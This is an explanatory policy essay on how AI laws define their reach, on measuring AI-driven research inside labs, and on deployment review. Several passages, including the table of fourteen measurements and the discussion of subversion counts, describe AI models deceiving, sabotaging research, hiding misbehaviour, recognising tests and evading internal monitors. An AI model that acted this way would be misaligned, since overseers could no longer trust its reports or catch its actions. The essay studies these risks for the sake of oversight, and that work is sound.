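The three states reserve their heaviest duties for "large frontier developers", companies that have trained a frontier model and, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. These companies must publish a framework explaining how they handle catastrophic risks, including those from using their models internally. In Illinois they must also hire an independent auditor every year, starting in 2028, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

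Some people who work on AI law would make the company the main trigger for regulation, an approach known as entity-based regulation. They point out that many dangerous choices affect every model a company builds, such as how well to guard its weights, which staff may use unfinished systems, and who can stop a training run. A rule for each model also gives the company a reason to stay just below the computation threshold, or to get similar abilities from several smaller models. Neither tactic would help the company avoid a law that applies to the company itself. Small firms and university laboratories can also tell at once that such a law doesn't apply to them.

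The weakness of this approach is that size is hard to measure. A start-up with $3 billion from investors, a very capable model and no customers would have no revenue, so it would not be a large frontier developer in any of the three states, though it would have the lighter duties there. Under the federal draft it would have no frontier duties, because the draft requires more than $50 million in revenue even for an ordinary "frontier developer". A threshold based on research spending would cover this company. Research spending seems the better measure of who is building powerful models, but it is easier to manipulate, because a company has some freedom in what it calls AI research, whereas its accountants already check its revenue.

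A law based on size alone would also cover too many companies. A supermarket chain can easily have $500 million in annual revenue, and nobody proposes requiring it to publish a framework on biological weapons. The state laws avoid this by applying only to companies with both a frontier model and high revenue. But each added condition also excludes some companies that the law should cover, such as the start-up.

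### The use

The EU's AI Act puts its most demanding rules on "high-risk" systems, which it defines by their purpose. One part of the high-risk list names fields such as employment, education, law enforcement, credit and critical infrastructure. The other covers AI that serves as a safety component in products that EU law already regulates, such as toys and medical devices. A two-person company that sells software for ranking job applicants is therefore covered, however small its model is.

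These rules were due to start in August 2026. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, in force since 27 July, postponed them. The law firm Cooley (2026) sets out the new timetable:

| Part of the AI Act | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Bans on certain practices | 2 February 2025 |
| Duties for general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 |
| Disclosure of chatbots and deepfakes, for new systems | 2 August 2026 |
| Machine-readable labels on AI-generated content, for systems already on the market | 2 December 2026 |
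| Ban on AI that makes sexual images of people without consent, or child sexual abuse material | 2 December 2026 |
| High-risk systems in listed fields | 2 December 2027 (originally 2 August 2026) |
| High-risk AI in regulated products | 2 August 2028 (originally 2 August 2027) |

Besides regulating uses of AI, the Act sets duties for general-purpose models that apply however customers use them. It also presumes that a model poses a systemic risk if it was trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations, a tenth of the American threshold.

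A list of fields is easy to understand but coarse, because personnel departments use software both to rank candidates and to convert their CVs to another file format. The Act therefore exempts systems that perform a narrow procedural task, and the supplier decides whether its own system qualifies. The European Commission proposed that suppliers claiming this exemption no longer have to register the system in a public database. The Parliament and Council refused, so suppliers must still register, though through a simpler procedure. The register gives outsiders a chance to notice when a supplier has described a ranking program as a filing aid.

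The exemption for existing products is a larger gap. According to Cooley, a supplier that lawfully puts a high-risk system on the market before the rules start can keep selling that type without new obligations until it significantly changes the design. An employer could therefore be using an exempt hiring program well after December 2027. A harmful use that nobody thought to list also stays outside the high-risk rules until legislators add it.

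### The single decision

Colorado's law draws the boundary by how software affects decisions about individual people. Under the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), which Governor Jared Polis signed on 14 May, duties arise when software "materially influences" a consequential decision. The output must be more than a trivial factor in the decision and must affect the outcome, for instance by ranking or scoring people. This law too has a list of fields, and the decision must concern one of them (education, employment, housing, finance, insurance, health care or essential public services), but using software in a listed field doesn't trigger the duties by itself.

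As the law is meant to work, an employer must tell a job applicant that it uses such software, though a prominent link on the application page is enough. If it rejects her, it has 30 days to describe in plain language the decision and the software's part in it, and to tell her how to find out the software's name, version and developer and what kinds of data it used. She can correct wrong facts about herself and ask a person to reconsider, "to the extent commercially reasonable". That person must have the training to review the decision and the authority to change it, must look at the underlying evidence, and may not simply default to the software's output. The employer must keep records for three years.

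Most of this would have helped the applicant whom a program ranked 300th out of 400, since she couldn't have known the program existed. But she couldn't sue under the act, because only the state's attorney general can enforce it. Until 2030, he must usually give the company 60 days to fix a curable violation before taking action.

The act replaces a broader 2024 Colorado law that never took effect. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026), the legislature dropped the duty of care, the risk-management programmes and the impact assessments. Companies also no longer have to tell the attorney general about discrimination they discover. The new law keeps the division between developers and deployers, the developer's duty to document its product, the notices, and the right to challenge a decision.

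Colorado's new act narrows the duties more clearly than it narrows who has them. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) points out that the legislature removed exemptions for banks and credit unions and cut back those for health care. It also lowered the degree of influence software must have to fall under the law, which used to be a "substantial factor". The new act divides liability for discrimination between developer and deployer according to fault, and they can't shift it by contract. Goodwin therefore expects some companies to keep testing their software to show that they took care.

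This trigger follows the argument from reasons and redress quite closely, but it misses harms that don't take the form of a decision. A hospital program that omits a penicillin allergy from a discharge summary has not refused anyone anything, and the act excludes tools used solely to summarise information for human review. The act also excludes fraud prevention, so a Colorado counterpart of the British fraud score might fall outside it, even though public benefits are on the list. The drafting is ambiguous, however, and the fraud exclusion may cover only controls that other laws require. A court might have to decide.

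The act is due to take effect on 1 January 2027, but it isn't clear when the state can enforce it. Elon Musk's company xAI sued over the 2024 law in April. The attorney general agreed not to enforce that law until 14 days after a ruling on xAI's request for an injunction, and the court's order applies the same delay to any replacement. Enforcement was still suspended in October, according to *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* (Mills, 2026).

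### Four cases under each trigger

Four cases show how much a law's reach depends on its trigger. In the first, a developer's staff write code with the company's unreleased frontier model. In the second, an employer ranks job applicants with a small model. In the third, a personal agent built on a frontier model makes purchases for its user. In the fourth, a company dismisses 500 people because AI now does their work. The table applies the laws just described to each case, assuming they are all in effect.

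| Case | Model (over 10<sup>26</sup> operations) | Company (frontier developer with over $500 million in revenue) | Use (EU high-risk list) | Decision (Colorado) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unreleased model used by staff | Covered, but no public report is due until release | Covered; the safety framework must address internal use | Not covered, unless staff use it in a listed field | Not covered, unless it influences a decision about someone, such as a pay rise |
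| Small model ranking applicants | Not covered | Not covered | Covered | Covered |
| Agent making purchases | Model covered, but only for catastrophic risks | Developer covered, but only for catastrophic risks | Usually not covered | Usually not covered |
| Layoffs because of AI | Not covered | Not covered | Covered only if software helps choose whom to dismiss | Covered only if software helps choose whom to dismiss |

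The first two rows leave nearly opposite gaps. A country with only frontier laws would have no AI-specific rule for the job applicant, and one with only use-based laws would have none for the unreleased model. Each law covers what its drafters were worried about, so neither gap is an oversight. But a legislature that wants to cover both cases needs two triggers, because lowering the 10<sup>26</sup> threshold enough to include the hiring program would also bring in a vast number of harmless programs.

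The purchasing agent is harder to cover. If it spends £400 on a flight to the wrong city, it hasn't caused a catastrophe, shopping isn't a high-risk field, and nobody has made a decision about the user's job or benefits. If the agent applies for a loan, the law covers the bank's scoring of the applicant but not the agent's choice of bank. The user would have to rely on contract and consumer law, which may be enough for a flight. For an agent with access to other people's systems, the law would have to apply according to what the agent has permission to do, and none of the four approaches is based on that.

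Layoffs don't fit either, because a company can close a department without using software output about any individual. Lawmakers have therefore used the layoff itself as the trigger. Large American employers already have to give notice of mass layoffs. Since 1 October 2026, employers in Connecticut that file these notices have also had to tell the state's Labor Department whether the layoffs are related to their use of AI. The federal draft would go further. If AI was a "substantial factor" in the layoffs, the employer would have to give 60 days' notice, name the AI involved, estimate the share of job losses due to it, and describe any retraining the employer had offered.

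These rules produce information but don't save any jobs, and the employer supplies the information. If a firm loses its biggest customer, introduces AI and dismisses 500 people in the same month, it could honestly blame either cause and will probably choose the one that sounds better to investors. A notice rule would also miss the graduates a firm never hires.

### Development, use and the federal bills

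In Congress, the choice of trigger also affects which level of government may act. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress, in a legislative framework, to override state AI laws it considered unduly burdensome and to keep states from regulating AI development.

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published the draft Great American AI Act in June. It would create federal duties much like those in the three state frontier laws and require licensed auditors to examine large developers every six months. In return, it would bar states for three years from enforcing any law "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model. States could still regulate what happens once a model is in use, and the act would not affect laws that apply to everyone.

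This might not neatly give frontier laws to the federal government and leave the rest to the states, as the lawyer Bullock (2026) explains in *Congress Should Do Something*. The draft defines development as what a developer does to a model before deploying it, including choosing training objectives, adjusting the weights, and deciding whether the model meets safety thresholds for deployment. Many rules about finished products affect those choices.

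A state law that bars chatbots from encouraging children to self-harm appears to regulate use, because it governs a service that a company offers to the public. It does regulate use if the company can comply by adding a filter to the finished chatbot. But if the only reliable way to comply is to retrain the model, the law in effect regulates how the company develops it. The same wording could therefore count as regulating use or development, depending on the state of the technology when a judge reads it.

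Bullock expects courts to look at a law's effect as well as its wording. He cites *National Meat Association v. Harris*, a Supreme Court case about a federal statute that barred states from regulating how slaughterhouses operate. California had banned the sale of certain pork. The Court held that the ban in effect regulated slaughterhouses, because otherwise a state could impose any rule on them by phrasing it as a rule about sales.

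On this reading, Bullock thinks the draft would almost certainly override Colorado's new act and a Texas law that forbids developing AI with the intention of producing illegal deepfakes. Colorado's act is one of the clearest examples of a law on everyday use, but it also requires developers to describe their training data and the known limits of their products. Bullock could be wrong about particular laws, since the courts have never interpreted the phrase "specifically regulating" in a preemption statute, and some commentators think the draft would override only the three frontier laws. But even the sponsors didn't take the narrowest reading. According to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), Trahan's office listed California's AB 2013, which requires developers to publish information about training data, among the laws that the draft would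 override.

That complicates the bargain between frontier and everyday rules in the earlier invented example. A supporter of the draft might well lose some everyday rules, either permanently or until the courts decided.

Bullock nevertheless wants a federal law. On 12 June the administration used export-control powers to bar foreign nationals from Anthropic's Fable 5 model, which in practice forced the company to withdraw it from the public. Officials decided this case by case, with no threshold a company could have checked in advance. With a published trigger, even a crude one, developers would at least know when the government is likely to step in.

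The sponsors rewrote the preemption clause. On 23 July they introduced the FRONTIER Act, which *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026) describes as part of the same broader framework. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, the bill would override state law only on the catastrophic risks that the federal rules address, and would leave child safety, privacy, consumer protection and government purchasing to the states. The advocacy group Public Knowledge, which had objected to the draft, now supports the bill. Americans for Responsible Innovation, in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, still criticises it for overriding state safeguards and for giving whistleblowers no way to report violations.

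The change improves the bill because it sorts laws by the harm they address instead of the stage of AI development they regulate. A judge would no longer need to decide whether a chatbot rule is about training, only whether it is about catastrophic risk, which is much easier to decide for most state laws.

Neither text had become law by early December 2026. The Great American AI Act remains a discussion draft. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) shows that the House referred the bill to two committees on the day it was introduced, and as of September it listed no further action. Eleven other AI-related bills cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026). This Congress ends on 3 January 2027, after which the sponsors would have to start again.

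### Frontier rules spread while rules on use shrank

Within about ten weeks in 2026, Colorado cut back its law, the EU postponed its high-risk rules, and Illinois became the third state with a frontier law. Someone who holds the narrow view might take this as a sign that legislators are starting to agree with it.

The complaints in Europe and Colorado were about whether the rules were workable, and none of them implies that unfair hiring or lending matters less than a catastrophe. In Europe, companies and member states complained that the technical standards for demonstrating compliance weren't ready, and the Commission said it wanted "timely, smooth, and proportionate implementation". In Colorado, Polis had worried about a "complex compliance regime" when he signed the original law in 2024. Industry kept up the pressure, and xAI's lawsuit added to it. The replacement had broad bipartisan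 support, according to CBS News' *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law*.

Supporters of the Illinois law did talk about catastrophe. Its sponsor, Senator Mary Edly-Allen, wanted safeguards in place "before a preventable catastrophe occurs", according to Illinois Senate Democrats' *Edly-Allen's landmark AI safety law to address catastrophic risks*. Pritzker gave a more political reason, saying that Congress and the president should be passing similar legislation but had been unwilling, Capitol News Illinois reported.

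Critics of Colorado's retreat now focus on the rules that will implement the new act. In October the privacy group EPIC and two consumer organisations asked the attorney general to strengthen them, while business wants them weaker. Crenshaw (2026), in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, writes for the US Chamber of Commerce that companies need at least twelve months after the final rules appear. The attorney general has promised to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations", but Crenshaw objects that the promise isn't binding and that the state has published no estimate of what compliance will cost. Both points are reasonable, though those who call the rules ruinous haven't published an estimate either.

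The European argument that missing standards justify a delay is sound for some duties and weak for others. A supplier can't easily prove that its software is accurate enough when nobody has settled how to measure accuracy. But an employer doesn't need a technical standard to tell applicants that software will rank them, so legislators could have let simple duties like that start on time.

Several rules also count against a general retreat from governing use. The regulation that postponed the high-risk rules also banned "nudifier" apps from 2 December 2026, including those already on sale. The EU's disclosure rules for new chatbots and deepfakes started on schedule in August. Colorado's new act applies to banks that the old one exempted. Connecticut added its layoff notice, Idaho has a law on chatbots and children, and Illinois prohibits employers from using AI in ways that result in illegal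 discrimination. Goodwin sees a shift from sprawling frameworks to rules against specific harms, which fits these cases better than a shift from everyday harms to catastrophic ones.

Legislators mostly kept duties to disclose information and dropped or delayed duties to set up internal processes. Colorado kept its notices and removed its impact assessments. The EU left chatbot disclosure alone, delayed the high-risk requirements, and softened the duty to train staff in using AI. The frontier laws also consist largely of duties to publish and report. The Illinois audits and the EU's four-month grace period for labelling are exceptions, but this division fits better than the one between frontier and everyday rules, which has more exceptions.

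It would also explain why frontier laws are comparatively easy to pass, since they apply to few companies and require little of them. Bullock supports California's light approach but notes that xAI complies by publishing a bare-bones framework that describes its practices in general terms. Colorado's 2024 law would have required many lenders, landlords and employers to run risk programmes. A frontier law that imposed a comparable burden, such as requiring a licence before every training run, might meet the same resistance. No state has tried that yet, and there are too few laws to separate the effect of the trigger from the effect of the burden.

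## Monitoring AI research and the use of AI inside the companies that build it

Frontier AI laws mostly require developers to publish and report information, which helps only if someone can check it. Much of what a regulator would want to check happens before release, in research that nobody outside the company sees. Research monitoring, the systematic tracking of AI research and its pace, would make some of this work visible to outsiders.

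People use the phrase "monitoring AI research" for three activities that intrude on researchers to very different degrees. A government can follow the field from public information. A company or an outside evaluator can measure how much of the company's research is now done by AI. A committee can examine a particular project or paper and decide whether it goes ahead. Someone who welcomes public statistics may strongly oppose giving a committee a veto.

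### Following the field from public data

Whittlestone and Clark (2021), in *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development*, argued that facial recognition and deepfakes had caught governments by surprise, although researchers had worked on the underlying techniques for more than a decade. They wanted governments to hire technical staff and continuously measure which topics attract the most papers, how fast scores rise on standard tests, which industries are adopting AI, and what harm it has caused. If officials saw that AI tools for attacking computers were improving much faster than tools for defending them, they could fund defence.

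Some of this work had already begun. In 2019 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology tested more than a hundred facial recognition systems and found that performance differed significantly between demographic groups. Whittlestone and Clark wanted a steady stream of such results instead of occasional audits.

Under the 2021 proposal, officials would have no privileged access to companies' internal work and would examine only what an ordinary customer could get. That makes the proposal easy to accept, but it covers less of the frontier now than it did in 2021. In 2024, many leading companies stopped disclosing how much computation they use for pre-training, as Chan, Padarath and colleagues note in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026). A company may also use a model internally without ever selling it.

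### Reviewing a project before it goes ahead

Prior review is more intrusive because the reviewer can say no. OpenAI's proposal for safety documentation before each reinforcement learning run on a frontier model is a mild version, and the approval requirement in the Sanders–Casar bill is much stronger.

Biologists have more experience with monitoring research. In December 2011, a US advisory board asked two journals to withhold details of experiments that had made H5N1 bird flu spread between ferrets. By the following spring, the board had accepted revised versions, and both journals published the work. The board saw the papers only after the experiments were finished, so it could limit who learned the method but couldn't stop scientists from making the virus. A committee that reviews projects can act earlier, but it has to judge them before anyone knows the results. In AI, a large training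 run has a clear starting point for such a review, but a new training method may begin as an experiment that takes one afternoon.

### Fourteen measurements of automated research

Chan and colleagues propose 14 ways to measure how far AI has taken over research at the companies that build it, and the effects of this change. Research includes choosing ideas, designing and running experiments, and analysing the results. One worry is that AI will speed up work on new abilities more than work on safety, partly because safety is harder to measure. Another is the "oversight gap", the difference between how much checking the research needs and how much it gets. If AI writes five times as much code and the same twenty people review it, the gap will probably grow, unless the code has fewer errors or AI helps review it.

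| Measurement | What it would reveal | How it could mislead | Who could collect it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores on research tasks | Whether AI could do the work | Real research is vaguer and takes longer; answers may leak into training data | Companies, outside testers |
| Trials of people, AI, and both together | Whether people still add anything | Results depend on the participants' skill and the tasks | Companies, outside researchers |
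| Planted sabotage | How often a company's checks catch an AI told to cause trouble | AI might never try this unprompted | Companies |
| Misalignment tests | Tendency to deceive, cheat or sabotage | Models may recognise a test and behave better | Companies, outside testers |
| Computation needed for a fixed score | Pace of progress | Doesn't identify the cause or the best possible score | Companies, outside researchers |
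| Staff surveys | Which teams find AI most useful | People misjudge their own productivity | Companies, with outside help on questions |
| AI's part in major decisions | Its influence on training runs and releases | Staff may play it down | Companies, reporting confidentially to governments |
| Researchers' time | A shift from doing research to directing AI | Time doesn't measure quality | Companies, with outside software |
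| Defects in AI's work | Errors that get past reviewers | Checks may miss errors typical of AI | Companies |
| Subversion incidents | Real attempts to sabotage research or hide misbehaviour | AI may evade detection | Companies, reporting confidentially to governments |
| Number and performance of researchers | Fewer people doing the same work | Hiring changes for many other reasons | Companies; outsiders from public profiles |
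| Use of computing power | More AI running inside the company | Efficiency and customer demand also change it | Companies, governments confidentially, outside estimators |
| Capital share of research spending | Money moving from staff to computing | Chip prices and bigger training runs also raise it | Companies, reporting confidentially to governments |
| Permission lists | What AI may do without approval | Practice may differ from the written rule | Companies |

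The capital share is the cost of computing for research divided by all research spending. A laboratory that spends $3 billion on computing and $1 billion on staff and everything else has a capital share of 75%. If it replaces researchers with AI agents, the share should rise. But if chip prices go up by half and nothing else changes, computing costs $4.5 billion and the share rises to 82%, even though AI has replaced no one. Accountants already have these figures, so the measure would take little work to collect, but a regulator would also need to know what the computing was for.

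How researchers spend their time is more direct evidence. Software would classify what appears on each researcher's screen, and the company would report the average time spent on each activity. A large shift from writing code to instructing AI and reviewing its output would be strong evidence of automation. The same records would show how many hours people spend on oversight, but not how carefully they do it. Some researchers will also dislike having their screens monitored.

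Counts of subversion incidents are harder to interpret, because the number can fall either when AI behaves better or when it hides better. Planting sabotage attempts helps a little, because it shows what share the monitors catch. If a company's monitors catch 60 of 100 planted attempts and 18 real ones in the same quarter, the true number of real attempts might be about 30. This assumes that real attempts are no harder to catch than planted ones, which could easily be wrong. The monitors also need outside testing. The evaluator METR and the non-profit Redwood Research spent three weeks inside OpenAI and found weaknesses in the system that monitored its internal AI agents up to 21 July, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). OpenAI says it has patched the weaknesses that affected its working systems, but METR hasn't verified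 this.

Staff surveys are the easiest monitoring method to run and probably the easiest to misread. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, a response to one such survey, starts with the questions of what the company asked and how long people spent answering. METR (2026) concluded in May that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, and objected to the sample size, wording and coarse questions of the staff survey behind the report.

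Chan and colleagues acknowledge that most of their measurements lag behind events. A high degree of automation also needn't mean fast progress, because AI could take over nearly every task while people still set the direction of research. If AI then took over setting the direction too, progress might jump while the measurements barely changed. Chan and colleagues recommend using several measurements together, which seems right. For example, AI's growing part in major decisions is much more worrying if defects in its work are also increasing.

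### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The best test so far of whether outsiders can measure this is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Between 12 August and 29 October, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff examined internal data and held about 15 interviews. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes METR's list of what it saw, which includes training metrics, benchmark scores for unreleased models and forecasts for a future one. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work.

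METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the rate were closer to 1.3 or 3 times the earlier one, and not everyone on its team agreed.

The main published evidence is an index that combines scores from many benchmarks. According to Bot Mutiny, the index rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. That interval covers uncertainty about each model's score but not the choice of method, and other methods gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. METR got 1.4 when it included models from all developers. Either Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or the company tunes its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do.

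Data on unreleased models changed what could be concluded about Anthropic's pace of progress. Mowshowitz argues that someone who looked only at public models could believe that the company had made one large jump and otherwise kept its old pace, but that reading doesn't fit once the internal models are included. This is the strongest reason to think that tracking public data isn't enough.

METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training computation as the cause of the current acceleration. It guessed that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration, although other factors probably played a large part in late 2025. Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that one researcher thought hiring was the biggest factor. AI could not yet independently make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training.

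### Why twice, eight times and twelve times can all be true

Other figures from Anthropic sound more dramatic. The company reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. In informal polls in October, staff said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains how such figures can be consistent with progress only doubling. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment. A model's abilities depend on both the computation used in training and the quality of the methods. Suppose each used to contribute half a unit of progress a year. If computation keeps growing at its old rate, doubling the total from one unit to two requires methods to contribute one and a half units, three times as much as before.

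Finding better methods takes both researchers' labour and computation for experiments. In a simple economic model where the two matter equally and computation follows its previous trend, output grows with the square root of labour, so tripling output takes nine times the labour. Cotra estimates that the required speed-up in labour was roughly four to nine times at first and is perhaps ten times by now, because easy discoveries run out.

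Estimates of how much AI speeds up research depend heavily on their assumptions. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher giving a personal opinion, calculates from the code figure that coding agents alone have more than doubled researchers' output. This holds only if a line of code is worth as much as it used to be, and others at METR disagree with the analysis. A regulator who received only the poll result could overestimate the pace of progress sixfold.

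### What Anthropic redacted and what its own report left out

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so readers have to take much of the argument on trust. METR could disclose the removals and list the missing topics, which included estimates of progress in methods and details of bottlenecks. METR also disclosed that one team member had discussed a role with Anthropic, received an offer during those talks, and declined it. A colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work.

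METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) compares Anthropic's public report from August with a private version. In the public version, Anthropic said that AI had made research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below 2 but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's own indicators.

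Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at twice the fastest sustained rate of progress from before AI contributed much, if AI is plausibly the cause of the speedup. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but it thought Anthropic had plausibly crossed its early warning threshold and that the public report understated the acceleration. In its amended S-1 securities filing of 10 November 2026, Anthropic said it had met the threshold for AI-accelerated progress, based on what it expects from future models and not on what it has observed.

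Outside monitoring is evidently feasible at a company that agrees to it. METR's work took about 28 person-weeks and gave the public a more accurate account than the company had given. It is much less clear that it would work at a company with something to hide. Anthropic supplied the data, could decline requests, and dropped a planned check of how it divides computing power between safety and capabilities. METR did not try the unreleased models and had not asked to. METR also notes that it could lose future access to companies if it criticises redactions.

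Amodei and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, both support placing outside evaluators inside the laboratories, according to *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026). A legal right of access would make the evaluators less dependent on the executives' goodwill.

### Where research and deployment stop being separate

When engineers let an unreleased model edit the company's code and launch experiments, the model is already in use, like a fraud classifier in a benefits office. Its work also contributes to research on the next model, and its mistakes may carry over into that model. A manager's routine decision about its permissions could therefore affect every later product.

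*Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) points out that AI systems used inside the companies that build them often have fewer safeguards than public ones. Companies use "helpful-only" versions, which comply with any request, and may give them access to infrastructure that a customer's chatbot would not have. Staff can also adjust internal systems every day, without a release date to prompt new tests.

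Kwon and Casper found three gaps in the EU's rules, the California and New York frontier laws, and a proposed federal law, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, as they stood in January 2026.

**Unclear scope.** The federal proposal would forbid deploying systems that don't comply, but it defines deployment as releasing a system from the developer's custody, so the ban would never apply to a system the developer keeps in-house. California and New York cover internal use but don't specify how much of it counts as "extensive". The EU's AI Act appears to cover a company's own use of a system, with an exception for systems built solely for scientific research. Kwon and Casper think speeding up commercial model development should not qualify for this exception, but the exception's limits remain untested.

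AI systems keep changing between fixed checkpoints. A company might assess a system in January, then retrain it on internal code and connect it to new tools throughout February. The company largely decides which changes are big enough to report, and it could call each one minor even if together they produce a very different system. California and New York also require quarterly summaries, but if a company's rate of progress doubles, each quarter brings as much change as six months used to.

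Customers, journalists and competitors notice problems with a public AI product, but they never see an internal one. The federal proposal would let officials demand code and model weights, but they may need inside information to find out which companies the law covers. New York eases this problem by requiring large developers to register, though they don't have to list their internal systems. The quarterly reports in both states are summaries that officials cannot independently verify.

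Anthropic's August report illustrates what a summary can leave out. Kwon and Casper wrote before Illinois passed its law, which will require annual audits from 2028. Those audits could close part of the gap in verification.

### Secrets, freedom and small laboratories

Companies have good reasons to keep some of this information secret. A breakdown of how a company uses its computing power would show rivals which methods it considers most promising, and a detailed permission list could help an intruder. Chan and colleagues suggest confidential reports to governments, possibly combined into totals for the whole industry. Totals protect secrets poorly when few companies report. If only two do, each can subtract its own figure to learn the other's. Confidential reports to a regulator avoid that problem, but the public then has to trust the regulator's interpretation, and hackers can break into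 government systems.

Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its safety policy, accepted that the company's redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details could show other laboratories how to go faster. This argument goes beyond ordinary commercial secrecy, and anyone who fears a race between developers has reason to take it seriously. A report written to reduce danger would increase it if it taught a less careful company which methods work. But outsiders can't tell which redactions prevent that and which only protect Anthropic, which was preparing to sell shares to the public at the time. An official with no stake in the company could judge this by reading the full text. Mowshowitz suggests that Congress subpoena the evidence, but a permanent office with technical staff would probably make better use of it.

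Freedom of inquiry is mainly an argument against prior review. A scientist who needs permission may drop an odd idea that the committee would have approved, and the loss would go unnoticed. In the United States, a law that required approval before publication would also raise First Amendment problems. Counting published papers or measuring automation doesn't stop anyone from doing research, though Kwon and Casper warn that drawing the line between research and use in the wrong place could burden legitimate research. It seems reasonable to reserve prior review for the few projects that could do great harm before anyone could react, such as the largest training runs, and to rely on measurement for the rest.

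Small laboratories could not carry out most of the 14 measurements. A university group of six, for example, can't build a system that tags every line of code AI has written. Such a group can't train a frontier model either, so a size threshold can exempt it with little added risk. Computing power is a better basis for that threshold than staff numbers. Companies that have automated most of their research may employ few people, so a threshold based on staff could exempt them, but they still need plenty of computing power to run their automated researchers.

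A reporting duty also gives companies a reason to distort their figures. Chan and colleagues mention that a company might understate its automation for fear of government intervention. Outside checks like METR's are the main remedy, and they would work better if every large developer faced them at the same time, because no company would have to reveal information that its rivals could keep secret.

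### Which risks research monitoring would reduce

Measurement inside frontier companies mostly serves people who worry about loss of control and other catastrophes. Those who hold the narrow view because of these worries should support it, even though it means examining routine choices about what an internal coding agent may do. Casar's "skinny bill" on recursive self-improvement would depend on such measurement. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, asks what counts as AI-driven self-improvement, and a regulator could hardly enforce the bill's ban without answering that question and having some way to measure such improvement. Measurement could also help with job loss, since the pace of progress affects how long workers have to retrain.

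This monitoring would do much less about everyday harms. A benefits claimant could not learn from any of the 14 measurements why a program had flagged her. Permission lists transfer most easily, because a hospital that connects an AI agent to its suppliers' networks could keep one too. Tracking from public data covers both kinds of risk, since Whittlestone and Clark want governments to follow new abilities, test products for bias and record the harm those products cause. If a health regulator learned that models were improving twice as fast, it could bring forward its next review of hospital software, but it would still have to find out which hospitals were using which software.

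## Deciding which systems to deploy

Before an AI model can affect a patient or a benefits claimant, its developer has to release it, and a hospital or public office has to adopt it for a particular task. The developer's approval settles only the first of these decisions, though it can seem to settle both.

A release decision concerns everyone who might get hold of a model, so the developer mainly looks for severe dangers. OpenAI judged in *Path to Astra* (September 2026) that its GPT-6 Astra model met its "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity. With the right tools and access, the model could find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them, without a person guiding each step. OpenAI therefore required stronger safeguards. But a hospital can't tell from this judgment how often Astra would leave an allergy out of a discharge summary.

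Suppose the model leaves something important out of one summary in 200. If the hospital discharges 40,000 patients a year, 200 of them would go home with a dangerous gap in their records unless somebody checked the summaries, and only the hospital knows whether anybody does.

Medicines also go through two decisions. A regulator approves a drug for named conditions, and a doctor then decides whether a particular patient should take it. A general-purpose model comes with no list of approved uses, so a hospital deploying one has more to decide than a doctor prescribing a drug. The hospital cannot do the developer's job, however, because it has no means of testing whether the model would help someone build a biological weapon.

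### Safety cases and staged review

OpenAI reviews a frontier model before employees can use it for ordinary work, and again before the public can use it. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report on *Managing frontier AI risk*, explains that each review covers both the model and its safeguards. OpenAI may stop training or cancel a release if the evidence falls short of its standard.

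OpenAI uses four layers of safeguards. It trains the model to behave as intended, restricts the files and networks it can reach, blocks dangerous requests and actions, and monitors what it does. During research, the company relies mainly on isolating the model in a sandbox and monitoring it, because it can't yet trust the model's behaviour. Employees then use the model outside the sandbox, where its behaviour matters more because it can reach the internet and the company's source code. Before a public release, OpenAI runs further tests and publishes the results. For its most capable models, it also brings in outside testers and reviews the warnings its monitors raised while employees used the model.

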